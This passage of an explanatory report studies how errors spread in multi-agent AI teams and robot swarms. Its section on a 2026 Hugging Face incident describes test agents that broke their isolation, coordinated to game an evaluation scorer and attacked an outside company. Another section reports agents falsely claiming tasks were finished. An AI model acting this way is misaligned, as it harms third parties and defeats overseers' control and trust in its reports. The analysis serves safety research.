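Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, independent teams multiply errors by 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. They attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

From the text the agents produced as they worked, the researchers estimated how much extra work arises when coordination fails, and the factor of 17 refers to this estimate. Independent teams could not have gotten 17 times as many answers wrong, because a single agent already failed on about half of the tasks.

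They define a second factor for wrong answers, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In the average results they list, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, so the factor for independent teams is 63.0/53.4, or about 1.18. For the other three team structures, the factor is between 0.98 and 1.03, so they failed about as often as an agent working alone.

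The larger factor is also hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures for these teams when they sorted errors by type, yet the same teams have by far the highest score on a measure of coordination failure. The factor also did little to predict which teams succeeded once the researchers had allowed for cost and the other features of each structure (*p* = 0.658), though there were signs that it mattered more on tasks that single agents did well.

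Having another agent review the work seems to catch omissions. Agents working alone forgot or left out something they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and independent teams did so in 24.1%. The rate was lower in teams where agents debated (11.2%) or a coordinator combined the work (8.3%).

The same messages also create new kinds of errors. Agents misread one another, or two of them took the same job, in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complex structure. Adding direct links to a team that already had a coordinator gave its members more chances to both correct and confuse one another, and on average the team did no better. These figures compare whole teams, so they don't show how an error passes from one agent to the next. Tracing that requires planting an error and following it.

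### Harm when nobody has failed

No agent in the Minecraft team malfunctioned. One found the right recipe and another reported the inventory correctly, but the team did worse than a single agent would have. The missed launcher, by contrast, was a malfunction, because the program was supposed to flag launchers and did not flag this one.

An agent fails when it does not do what its role requires. If a failed agent causes harm, the team can repair it, replace it or check its work, but if every agent did its job and the combination was harmful, somebody has to change the roles, the timing or the messages instead. Investigators who look only for a culprit may blame an agent that was working properly and leave the real problem unfixed.

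In 1997, the computer scientist Milind Tambe described an early example from a team of simulated helicopter pilots. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the others took a detour around a threat that no longer existed. The detour would have been the right choice if he had not fired. His shot succeeded, but it didn't help the others on their route because they didn't know about it. A short message could have saved them the detour.

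Whether the pilot failed depends on what his job was. He did it perfectly if he only had to destroy threats, but he did half of it if he also had to report destroying them. The job description therefore determines which of the two sorts of harm this was. Designers can use this by adding a duty to report, which turns a harm that nobody was responsible for into a fault that somebody can notice and correct.

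Assaad writes that effective communication is essential to fixing incorrect outputs before they spread through an operation. The helicopter team shows that agents need to communicate correct outputs too. The pilots needed the news about the vehicle because it would have changed their route. But sharing everything can waste resources. The Minecraft agents wasted their budget on accurate messages that changed nothing, such as reports on an inventory that everyone could see.

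Testing the members separately will not reveal this kind of harm. The helicopter pilot would have earned full marks on a shooting test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists groupthink, shared blind spots and coordination failures among the risks that tests of single AI agents do not capture. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for dangers before a system is used, is one way to look for acts that are safe individually but unsafe together.

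In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave language-model agents a good deal of freedom in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files, memory that lasted between sessions, and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, and wrote up eleven cases. In several, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. This is a failure by one agent, and the harm it does depends on who acts on the report.

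Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. This is harder to classify, because a team usually benefits when its members learn methods from one another. If one agent finds a faster way to search its files, the others should probably copy it. But bad methods spread just as easily as good ones unless the agents copying them can tell the difference, so one agent's mistake can become the whole team's.

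The researchers also saw agents use up resources without control. Two agents could do this together while each follows its instructions exactly. If both are told to answer every message promptly, a polite acknowledgement from one requires a reply from the other, which requires another acknowledgement, and the exchange could go on for days until a person notices or the money runs out. A limit on replies, or a rule that acknowledgements need no answer, would end it.

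The study shows that such things can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they happen in normal use. It was exploratory, the researchers sometimes tried to cause trouble on purpose, and its eleven cases were selected.

### The Hugging Face incident

Cooperation that works well for the agents can also harm other people. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many of them found a way to communicate, and a large group then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

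OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

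Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of unintended flaws in the test. They organised themselves to find a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. One agent became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming ownership of a job, putting work on hold and vetoing an action, although they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. They were a team, with distinct roles and one overall goal, although nobody at OpenAI had set out to create one.

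The attack grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would give them clues.

The agents helped one another a great deal. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This comparison is a judgement because nobody ran the same test with communication switched off. The researchers add that it is difficult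 to say how much of the coordination advanced the agents' aims and how much was a distraction.

When an agent sacrifices its own task to learn something about the scorer, it lowers its own score but helps the group's project, because hundreds of other agents can use the result. It also spoils the measurement for OpenAI, which wanted to know how well its models could hack, and contributes to a project that ended with intruders in Hugging Face's systems. More detail about the act can't settle whether it was helpful or harmful. That depends on the goal and limits we choose, and here the limits should obviously include not breaking into a company that had no part in the test.

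Wijk and colleagues found that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Designers normally want agents to be willing to help their teammates, but in this group that willingness made it easy to recruit agents for the attack.

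So the incident partly fits both categories, harm from a failed agent and harm without one. By OpenAI's standards, hundreds of agents failed, because they did things their tasks did not allow. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. But an inspector who checked only whether the agents shared information, divided the work and supported one another would have found that they worked fairly well as a team.

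By July 13, the agents' cooperation had not achieved its main aim, which was to find a general way around the scorer. Much of their effort had also been unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they did not use them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Like Tambe's pilots, the agents planned their way around an obstacle that wasn't there, but the agents went through another company's computers to do it.

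The evidence is unusually direct, but it has gaps. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the researchers had to give much of the reading to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data left out a small fraction of the communication. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but they accepted credits to run OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The totals are probably about right, but claims about why the agents acted as they did rest on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

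OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards at the time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Checking that claim was not part of the three researchers' assignment. A simpler monitor that looked for any messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated might also have worked. The agents set up the board on the evening of July 8 and began the attack early on July 11, so the monitor would have had more than two days to alert someone.

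## How one agent's error passes to the next

The survey team's handovers form a chain of five members: drone, vehicle, program, commander and section. Suppose each member does its part correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the result. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the team fails on about two tasks in five even though each member fails on only one in ten. For the team to succeed 90% of the time, each member would have to be right about 97.9% of the time.

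Correction improves these figures. If each agent makes an error with probability *e*, and the team corrects a share *c* of errors at the step where they occur, a chain of *n* agents succeeds with probability

[1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]^*n*.

With five agents that each have a 10% error rate, correcting half of all errors gives a 77% chance (0.95^5) that no error remains. Correcting only a tenth of them gives a 62% chance (0.91^5), slightly above the 59% chance (0.9^5) with no correction.

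The formula assumes that errors are independent, that nobody repairs an error after it gets past its own step, and that every error matters. Independence is doubtful when the agents run on the same model, since they tend to fail on the same tasks. This overlap helps a chain, because if all five agents fail on exactly the same tenth of the tasks, the chain still succeeds on the other 90%. But agents with the same weaknesses are also bad at catching one another's mistakes, so *c* falls.

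A single check at the end that corrects half of the wrong results would raise the share of correct results from 59% to about 80%. This is slightly better than correcting half of the errors at every step, because one repair can undo several mistakes. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to check early, but there are practical reasons. Later work may hide an error, and nobody can take back an order that the section has already carried out.

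Many errors are also harmless. If the program gets a truck's colour wrong, the commander will probably make the same decision anyway.

The value of *c* depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that mistakes in software show up quickly, because a computer can test the code. A long plan has no known right answer to check against, so early errors compound through every later step. A diagram of a team doesn't show how large *c* is, so researchers have to study teams that failed, or plant errors and see what happens.

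### Where the errors start

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of language-model teams into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. About a third of the labelled failures were misalignments between agents, such as one agent withholding information or ignoring what another had told it. The rest were faults in the system's design and instructions, or failures to check the result properly.

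A label of this sort describes how a failure looked, which may not be how it began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. That mistake first corrupted the plans, facts or beliefs an agent was working from in 71 runs, and messages or assignments between agents in only 11. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

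The two studies count different things, so their findings may be compatible. When Wang and colleagues applied the MAST labels to their own runs, the failures in the 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" had five different kinds of origin. Some checkers had approved an invented fact. Others had carefully checked the answer to the wrong question, because a manager had passed on a garbled version of the task. A better checker might have helped in all these runs, but it would have needed to check different things in different runs.

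Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the handovers themselves. Their annotators went through 824 logs and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four types:

| Type | Share | What it might look like in the survey team |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value or malformed result | 36.8% | The program sends the commander the wrong coordinates |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1% | An image arrives without the time when the drone took it |
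| Referential drift: one term, two meanings | 27.3% | "The northern building" means one house to the commander and another to the section |
| Capability gap: a job the receiver cannot do | 6.8% | The commander asks a program that only labels vehicles whether a crowd is hostile |

The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and colleagues conclude that these errors account for most failures in such teams, but the shares add up to 100%, so they show only the mix of handover errors, not how many failures come from handovers. Signal corruption, the largest group, seems to begin inside the sending agent, which fits the finding that most errors start before the handover.

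Some errors do not come from any agent. In one system that Wang and colleagues studied, a coordinator directs several specialists. In 26 of the system's 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25, so an engineer who trusted the labels would have tried to fix the wrong part.

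### Planting an error

Records of failures show where errors spread, but not what would have happened without them. Researchers can test this with fault injection, in which they plant a known fault in one agent and compare how the team performs with and without it.

Huang and colleagues compared team structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) by making agents produce faulty work in six systems and on four kinds of task. In some teams the agents worked in a line, in others they all talked to one another as equals, and in others one agent directed several that could also talk among themselves. Performance fell by 5.5% in the teams with a leader, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that both the leader and the other workers might notice a worker's fault.

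A leader can also spread errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in two frameworks where a central agent leads the others. When they gave it to the leader, it spread directly to the whole team. When they gave it to a worker, it had to get past the leader first, and the rate of spread was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks. They put a false statement, an outdated notice about the move of a data source, into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. They then counted the agents that relied on the notice, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even though some of these teams had a reviewer. In chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In teams with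 a central agent, it reached all the workers as soon as that agent adopted it.

This was a hard test, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions and may have had nothing to check the notice against. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim into the team's ordinary messages, it hardly ever reached the final result. Whether a planted error gets that far evidently depends heavily on how trustworthy its source appears.

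Xie and colleagues also describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the chance that agent *i* relies on the error in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages *i* reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message succeeds. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, the best fit was a β of 0.37. An agent that reads one teammate with the error then has a 37% chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads three has a 75% chance. Repetition by several teammates can therefore do what a single message would probably not.

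Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this equation. An error will tend to grow at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius, a number calculated from the map of who reads whom. But ρ is zero for any team without loops, so the rule would rate a strictly one-way chain as safe, even though an error can travel all the way down one. They reasonably call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

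Their evidence that late correction is harder is also weaker than it looks. When they intervened at turn 2, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of work containing the error. The figure was 2.9 rounds at turn 4 and 3.9 at turn 6. These figures measure how much faulty work somebody has to redo, which would rise with time even if agents accepted a late correction as readily as an early one.

### Adding up the paths

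Planting every possible error in every agent of a large team would take a very long time. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called REPA, which measures how each agent responds to errors and uses those measurements to calculate the effect on the team.

The researchers first have a team answer the same question twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a planted error, such as a changed date in a source document. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives four scores between 0 and 1, for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.

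From many such pairs, they estimate a *response matrix* for each agent, a four-by-four grid of numbers that converts changes in the agent's input into expected changes in its output. The number linking factual errors in the input to factual errors in the output is large for an agent that usually repeats false dates and small for one that usually corrects them. They also estimate how messages from several agents combine into one agent's input.

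Multiplying these together gives a number, or strictly a small grid of numbers, for each link in the team. It states how much a change in one agent's output alters the output of an agent that reads it. Yu and colleagues collect all the links in a large matrix *W*. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the effects that travel over two links, and *W*^*k* gives those that travel over *k* links. The total is

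*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*^*L*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the change in an agent's own output, and *L* is the number of links in the longest path. If two agents talk back and forth, each turn counts as a separate step, so the sum always comes to an end.

Suppose a planner sends its plan to a worker and a checker, and the worker sends a draft to the checker. Suppose also that 0.8 of any change in the plan shows up in the draft, 0.5 of any change in the draft shows up in the checker's report, and 0.3 of any change in the plan reaches the report directly. The path through the worker contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the direct path contributes 0.3, so the plan's effects on the report add up to 0.7. Replacing the worker with one that never passes on an error would still leave the 0.3 from the direct path.

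Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen language models and six team structures, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted effects with the measured ones on questions they had not used for the estimates. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was between 0.83 and 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignores the team's structure and relates the planted error directly to the final output.

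REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. They were off by only 0.02 on average for questions about DNA, but by 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, even though the ranking there was still good (0.82). An engineer could therefore use REPA to decide which team structure to worry about most, but not to guarantee that errors will stay below some limit.

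The scores should also be treated with caution because the language model that scored the changes received a note about the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it, and may not have ignored it completely. The researchers later checked how well such scores agree with those of stronger models, but they used a different scoring procedure.

The same study measured how planted errors affected the teams' accuracy. When every agent that read the source material received the error, accuracy fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Few of the errors reached the final answer in that case, probably because the other agents still had the correct material. The largest of the three models was the most accurate before errors were planted, but its teams still lost between 21 and 33 points when all the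 agents reading the source material received the error.

These results look very different from those of Xie and colleagues, whose notice reached every agent in most frameworks. But the agents in the two experiments had different ways to catch the error. A false date in one agent's copy of an article conflicts with every other agent's copy, while an outdated notice may conflict with nothing the team can see. In the survey team, the commander can check the program's wrong flag against the image if both are visible. If the commander sees only the flag, there may be nothing to check it against, as with the notice.

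Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose which agent to repair. They disabled agents by replacing their instructions with an order to produce only a placeholder, then restored one agent. An agent's work may deteriorate only because its input is bad, so REPA subtracts the deterioration attributable to upstream agents and picks the agent with the most left over. Accuracy had fallen from 0.32 to 0.17, and repairing that agent brought it back to 0.31. Repairing a random agent, the last agent or the one with the largest change worked less well.

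In a related test, this method found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for looking for the largest change. But the disabled agent output only a placeholder, which is easy to recognise. An agent that writes fluent but slightly wrong answers would be harder to find. The method also needs a fault-free run of the same task for comparison, which a commander in the field is unlikely to have.

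### Reporting an error and adopting it

Experiments of this kind need a reliable way to tell whether an agent has adopted another agent's error. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, shows how badly such a measurement can fail. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, claimed that agents contaminate one another when each sees everything the others write, but the current version withdraws that claim.

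The experiments used teams of three agents that plan a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, while the planner and the travel advisor had the right one. A language model judge read what each agent wrote and flagged every statement that contradicted the facts. In the later set of runs that Rodrigues re-examined, the judge flagged 28.9% of facts when the agents worked without messages and 55.4% when every agent saw every message, so the wrong city seemed to be spreading.

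But the judge also flagged sentences such as "the booking agent says Lisbon, but our task says Barcelona", in which the planner has caught the error rather than adopted it. Rodrigues had three other language models review 1,832 outputs and separate each agent's own claims from those it attributed to others. Counting only their own claims, the agents stated 12.5% of facts wrongly without messages and 10.4% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 mentioned the wrong city only as another agent's claim, and one gave the right city.

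Seeing its teammates' work may even have helped the booking agent, which had the bad instructions. It asserted the wrong city in 96% of its outputs when it worked without messages, and in 80% when it could read its teammates' objections. In the remaining 20%, it reported a conflict.

Errors may still spread despite this result. Only ten of the trials with full messages used this combination of task and model, and the agents were instructed to point out discrepancies. With agents built on another model, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong city. In a later set of trials, the result depended on how strictly two judges had to agree. No human has checked the labels yet.

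The mistake matters for the other experiments too. Xie and colleagues avoided its most obvious form by not counting agents that rejected the false notice. REPA predicts how much an agent's output changes, and a checker that adds a warning about a false date has also changed its output. Yu and colleagues' accuracy figures don't have this problem because they depend only on whether the final answer is right. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an agent may rely on an error without mentioning it.

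A team that uses the wrong measure of performance could punish the behaviour it needs. If a commander counts how often false reports appear in the team's messages, a program that repeats each doubtful report to question it will look like the worst member of the team.

### Warnings that nobody used

An agent that notices an error helps the team only if somebody acts on the warning. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on this evidence. Usually nobody mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, a checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

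There was often time to act before the failure became visible. In the larger of the two collections, the original error typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between it and the visible failure was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The gap varied a lot, and in one run it was 126 steps. Misreading errors tended to travel further than invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5.

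An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the error, so the same problem came back in a slightly different form.

The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent used the evidence and saved the task. These percentages therefore don't measure how often teams ignore evidence in general. A language model did all the annotation, and no person has checked a sample of its work. In 59% of the runs that could be compared, the model placed the start of the error within one step of where human labellers had put the decisive mistake. Some of the disagreement is natural, because the decisive mistake may come after the first one.

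### What helps at the handover

Designers can require agents to hand over work in a fixed form. Barrak (2025) tested this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, with a planner, an executor and a critic working in series. A structured handover with saved records of who did what made the team markedly more accurate than a simple chain. Required fields help catch missing details, because a program can detect an empty field, but this check misses a wrong number.

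One useful field would be the source of each claim. Wang and colleagues judged that recording where facts came from was the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other measure. Many of those runs involved facts that an agent had made up. The researchers based this judgement on records of the runs and did not rerun the tasks with the remedy in place.

Lin and colleagues took another approach with AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message passed between agents and decides whether to ask one of them a brief question. They trained it on examples from a stronger model, then rewarded it for questions that resolved the issue and penalized it for asking too often. Across four team frameworks and five sets of test questions, it raised average scores by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. The gain of "up to 4.69%" in the paper's summary comes from using the much larger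 GPT-5 to ask the questions.

On a set of school mathematics problems, asking questions with AgentAsk made one team 8% slower and added 4.9% to its costs, while using GPT-5 instead made it 29% slower and added 34%. Accuracy rose from 93.26% to 94.86% with AgentAsk and to 95.10% with GPT-5. AgentAsk stopped after a single question in 82.5% of cases where details were missing, but in only 49.5% of cases where an agent had the wrong skills for the job. Stopping after one question does not guarantee that the answer was correct.

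Teams can also add an independent check. Its value depends on how often it repairs wrong work and how often it spoils right work, both of which Barrak measured. If *a* is the accuracy before the check, *r* the share of wrong results it repairs and *h* the share of right results it spoils, the accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The check helps only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the checker must repair wrong results at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A checker that repairs half of the wrong results and spoils 5% of the right ones would raise accuracy from 90% to just 90.5%. At the end of the five-agent chain, where 59% of results are right, the same checker would raise accuracy to about 77%. A check therefore seems most worthwhile where work is often wrong, or where an undetected error would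 have serious consequences.

Some checks have done well in experiments. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge one another's work and added an inspector to review and correct messages. In the best case, this recovered 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. The filter sends contradictions back to the sender. Depending on the setting, uncertain claims can go through with a label or wait for verification. The table compares three settings with agents that only review their own messages. A token is a word or part of a word.

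| Check | Final results free of the planted error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, with labels on uncertain claims | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, which also verifies uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, which verifies all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

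The filter setting that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the protection. Verifying everything adds five percentage points but uses nearly three times as many tokens. Protection was below average in some cases. In one framework, the setting with the fewest tokens kept only 58% of results free of an error that the researchers had presented as company policy. The filter could also consult a store of knowledge that the researchers had built for it, which a team on an unfamiliar task may not have.

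When Xie and colleagues set the filter to detect false claims without blocking them or sending them back, only 3.1% of results stayed free of the error, about the same as with no filter (2.2%), even though the team still did the extra work of checking. Similarly, in the failed runs, agents noticed problems but left the false belief in place.

A team can also give an agent better evidence instead of checking messages. Yu and colleagues used REPA to pick one agent and gave it passages retrieved from a collection of documents. On average, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and token use by 16% compared with no retrieval. Giving the passages to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens and was not always more accurate. The test had no planted errors, so it shows that the evidence helped with the questions, but not that it would stop an error from spreading through the team.

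Wang and colleagues estimate that restarting an agent from a state saved just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. This method has the advantage of requiring no understanding of the error. In 56 other runs, however, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

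## What a partly failed member does to the rest of the group

An error in a chain of handovers travels one way, from each agent to the next. When dependence is reciprocal, a fault can spread in every direction, because every member keeps adjusting to the others. The survey team's ten drones, for example, might fly in formation, each at a set distance from its neighbours. If one drone's battery dies and it falls, the others close the gap and fly on. If its motors only lose power and it slows to walking pace, its neighbours slow down to keep their distance, and then their neighbours do the same, until all ten are flying at walking pace. The slow drone reports its position correctly throughout, and the others behave as designed.

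The slow drone has a partial failure, a fault that leaves an agent active in the team but wrong, slow or stuck in some function. A partly failed drone can keep influencing the others, whereas a dead one stops contributing.

The difference can be large. If a team needs at least *k* of its *n* drones, and each works with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of success is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

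where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* drones from *n*. Engineers call this a k-out-of-n system. With ten drones that are each 95% reliable, any eight of which can do the job, the team succeeds 98.8% of the time. But if a single partial failure stops everyone, and every failure is of that kind, all ten drones have to work. The chance of success is then 0.95^10, or 59.9%, with drones that are no less reliable than before.

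Real failures will be a mixture of the two. If one failure in ten stops the whole formation and the other nine only remove a drone, the team's chance of failing is about 5.7%, up from 1.2% when every failure only removes a drone. The rarer kind of failure therefore accounts for most of the risk.

### Moving together to a beacon

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, looked for such faults in a swarm of simple wheeled robots that had to travel to a beacon together and surround it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill to contain it. Each robot broadcasts its identity and those of its immediate neighbours over a short-range radio. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still reach the missing one. If only a few can, the robot is probably leaving the group, so it turns around. A robot that can see the beacon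 turns around whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. This difference in behaviour moves the whole group towards the beacon.

The researchers listed six faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of the swarm, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one. The other six had serious effects, and all involved a robot that stayed where it was because its motors or control system had failed, while its radio kept working. The other robots try to stay in contact with it, so it holds them back.

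When a robot's radio fails, it wanders off and the swarm carries on without it. Winfield and Nembrini concluded that total failure, though worst for the individual robot, is the least serious failure for the swarm. A robot without power transmits nothing, so the others drive around it. They based these conclusions mostly on reasoning about the design, and assumed that only a few robots had failed, which they put conservatively at under 5% of the swarm.

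Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a similar swarm of ten real e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The robots used infrared light instead of radio. Each robot moved away from anything too close to it. After 2.5 seconds without needing to do this, it turned towards the swarm's centre, which it estimated from its neighbours' flashing lights.

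The robots could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching them, but not where it came from. Robots at the front blocked the light from those behind. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, and this difference was enough to move the swarm towards the beacon. The effect appeared only with at least five robots. In the terms used earlier for self-healing swarms, each robot depended on having enough others around it.

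The researchers made robots fail during the trials and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case:

| What failed | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to cover the same distance unhindered) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot's motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots' motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

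A dead robot added about a minute to a run, which is less than the normal variation between runs. A robot with dead motors and working lights added more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs. In the other runs, the failed robots held back up to three healthy ones, which then contributed no more to the swarm than the failed robots did.

A flat battery alone can cause this kind of failure. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks run until their wheels stopped. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. A robot with a failing battery may therefore anchor the group for about half an hour before it becomes a harmless obstacle.

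In their simulations of ten robots, the swarm reached the beacon after about 600 seconds with no failures, 700 with one robot immobile and 850 with two. With three immobile, it never arrived. The real swarm had coped less well with two failures, so the number at which a swarm gets stuck probably depends on the robots and the setting. In both cases, that number was well below five, which is how many failures the swarm should survive if it needs only five working robots.

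### Why extra robots may not help

More robots would seem to be the obvious remedy, since a k-out-of-n system gains spares as *n* grows. But each extra robot is also another possible anchor. Winfield and Nembrini captured this trade-off in a simple formula for the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots:

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and *p*₆ is the chance that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that the swarm has no anchor, which falls steadily as the swarm grows. The second is the chance that every robot fails completely, which soon becomes negligible. If *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₆ is 0.1, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots. The formula gives such a small number because it wrongly assumes that one working robot is enough to find the beacon. Three or four are too few, and the researchers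 warn against taking the number seriously.

Bjerknes and Winfield developed a better model by comparing how fast robots fail with how fast the swarm can leave failed robots behind. A swarm of *N* robots has a speed proportional to 1/√*N* and a diameter proportional to √*N*, so larger swarms are slower and wider. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to get clear of a failed robot. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time proportional to *N*. Ten robots needed 879 seconds to get clear of one with dead motors, or 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm.

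The researchers assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, based on records of 13 other robots. A swarm of ten needs 879 seconds to get clear, and each robot has about a 3% chance of failing in that time. A swarm of 40 needs almost an hour, which raises each robot's chance of failing to about 11.5%. The trials suggested that the swarm could tolerate failures in about a tenth of its members, so in a swarm of 40, more robots will often fail and anchor the swarm before it can get clear of the earlier ones.

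In the model, reliability falls from about 0.9 with 20 robots to about 0.5 with 40. Longer-lasting robots would help a great deal. If the average time to failure were 24 hours instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

These numbers are rough. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that swarms of every size can tolerate 10% failures, but they acknowledge that this figure comes from trials with ten robots. They also treat every failure as one that leaves a robot signalling with dead motors, although the eight-hour figure covers failures of all kinds. Their model therefore probably underestimates the size at which this swarm would stop working. But it shows that a larger swarm is not automatically more reliable, which is what they set out to prove.

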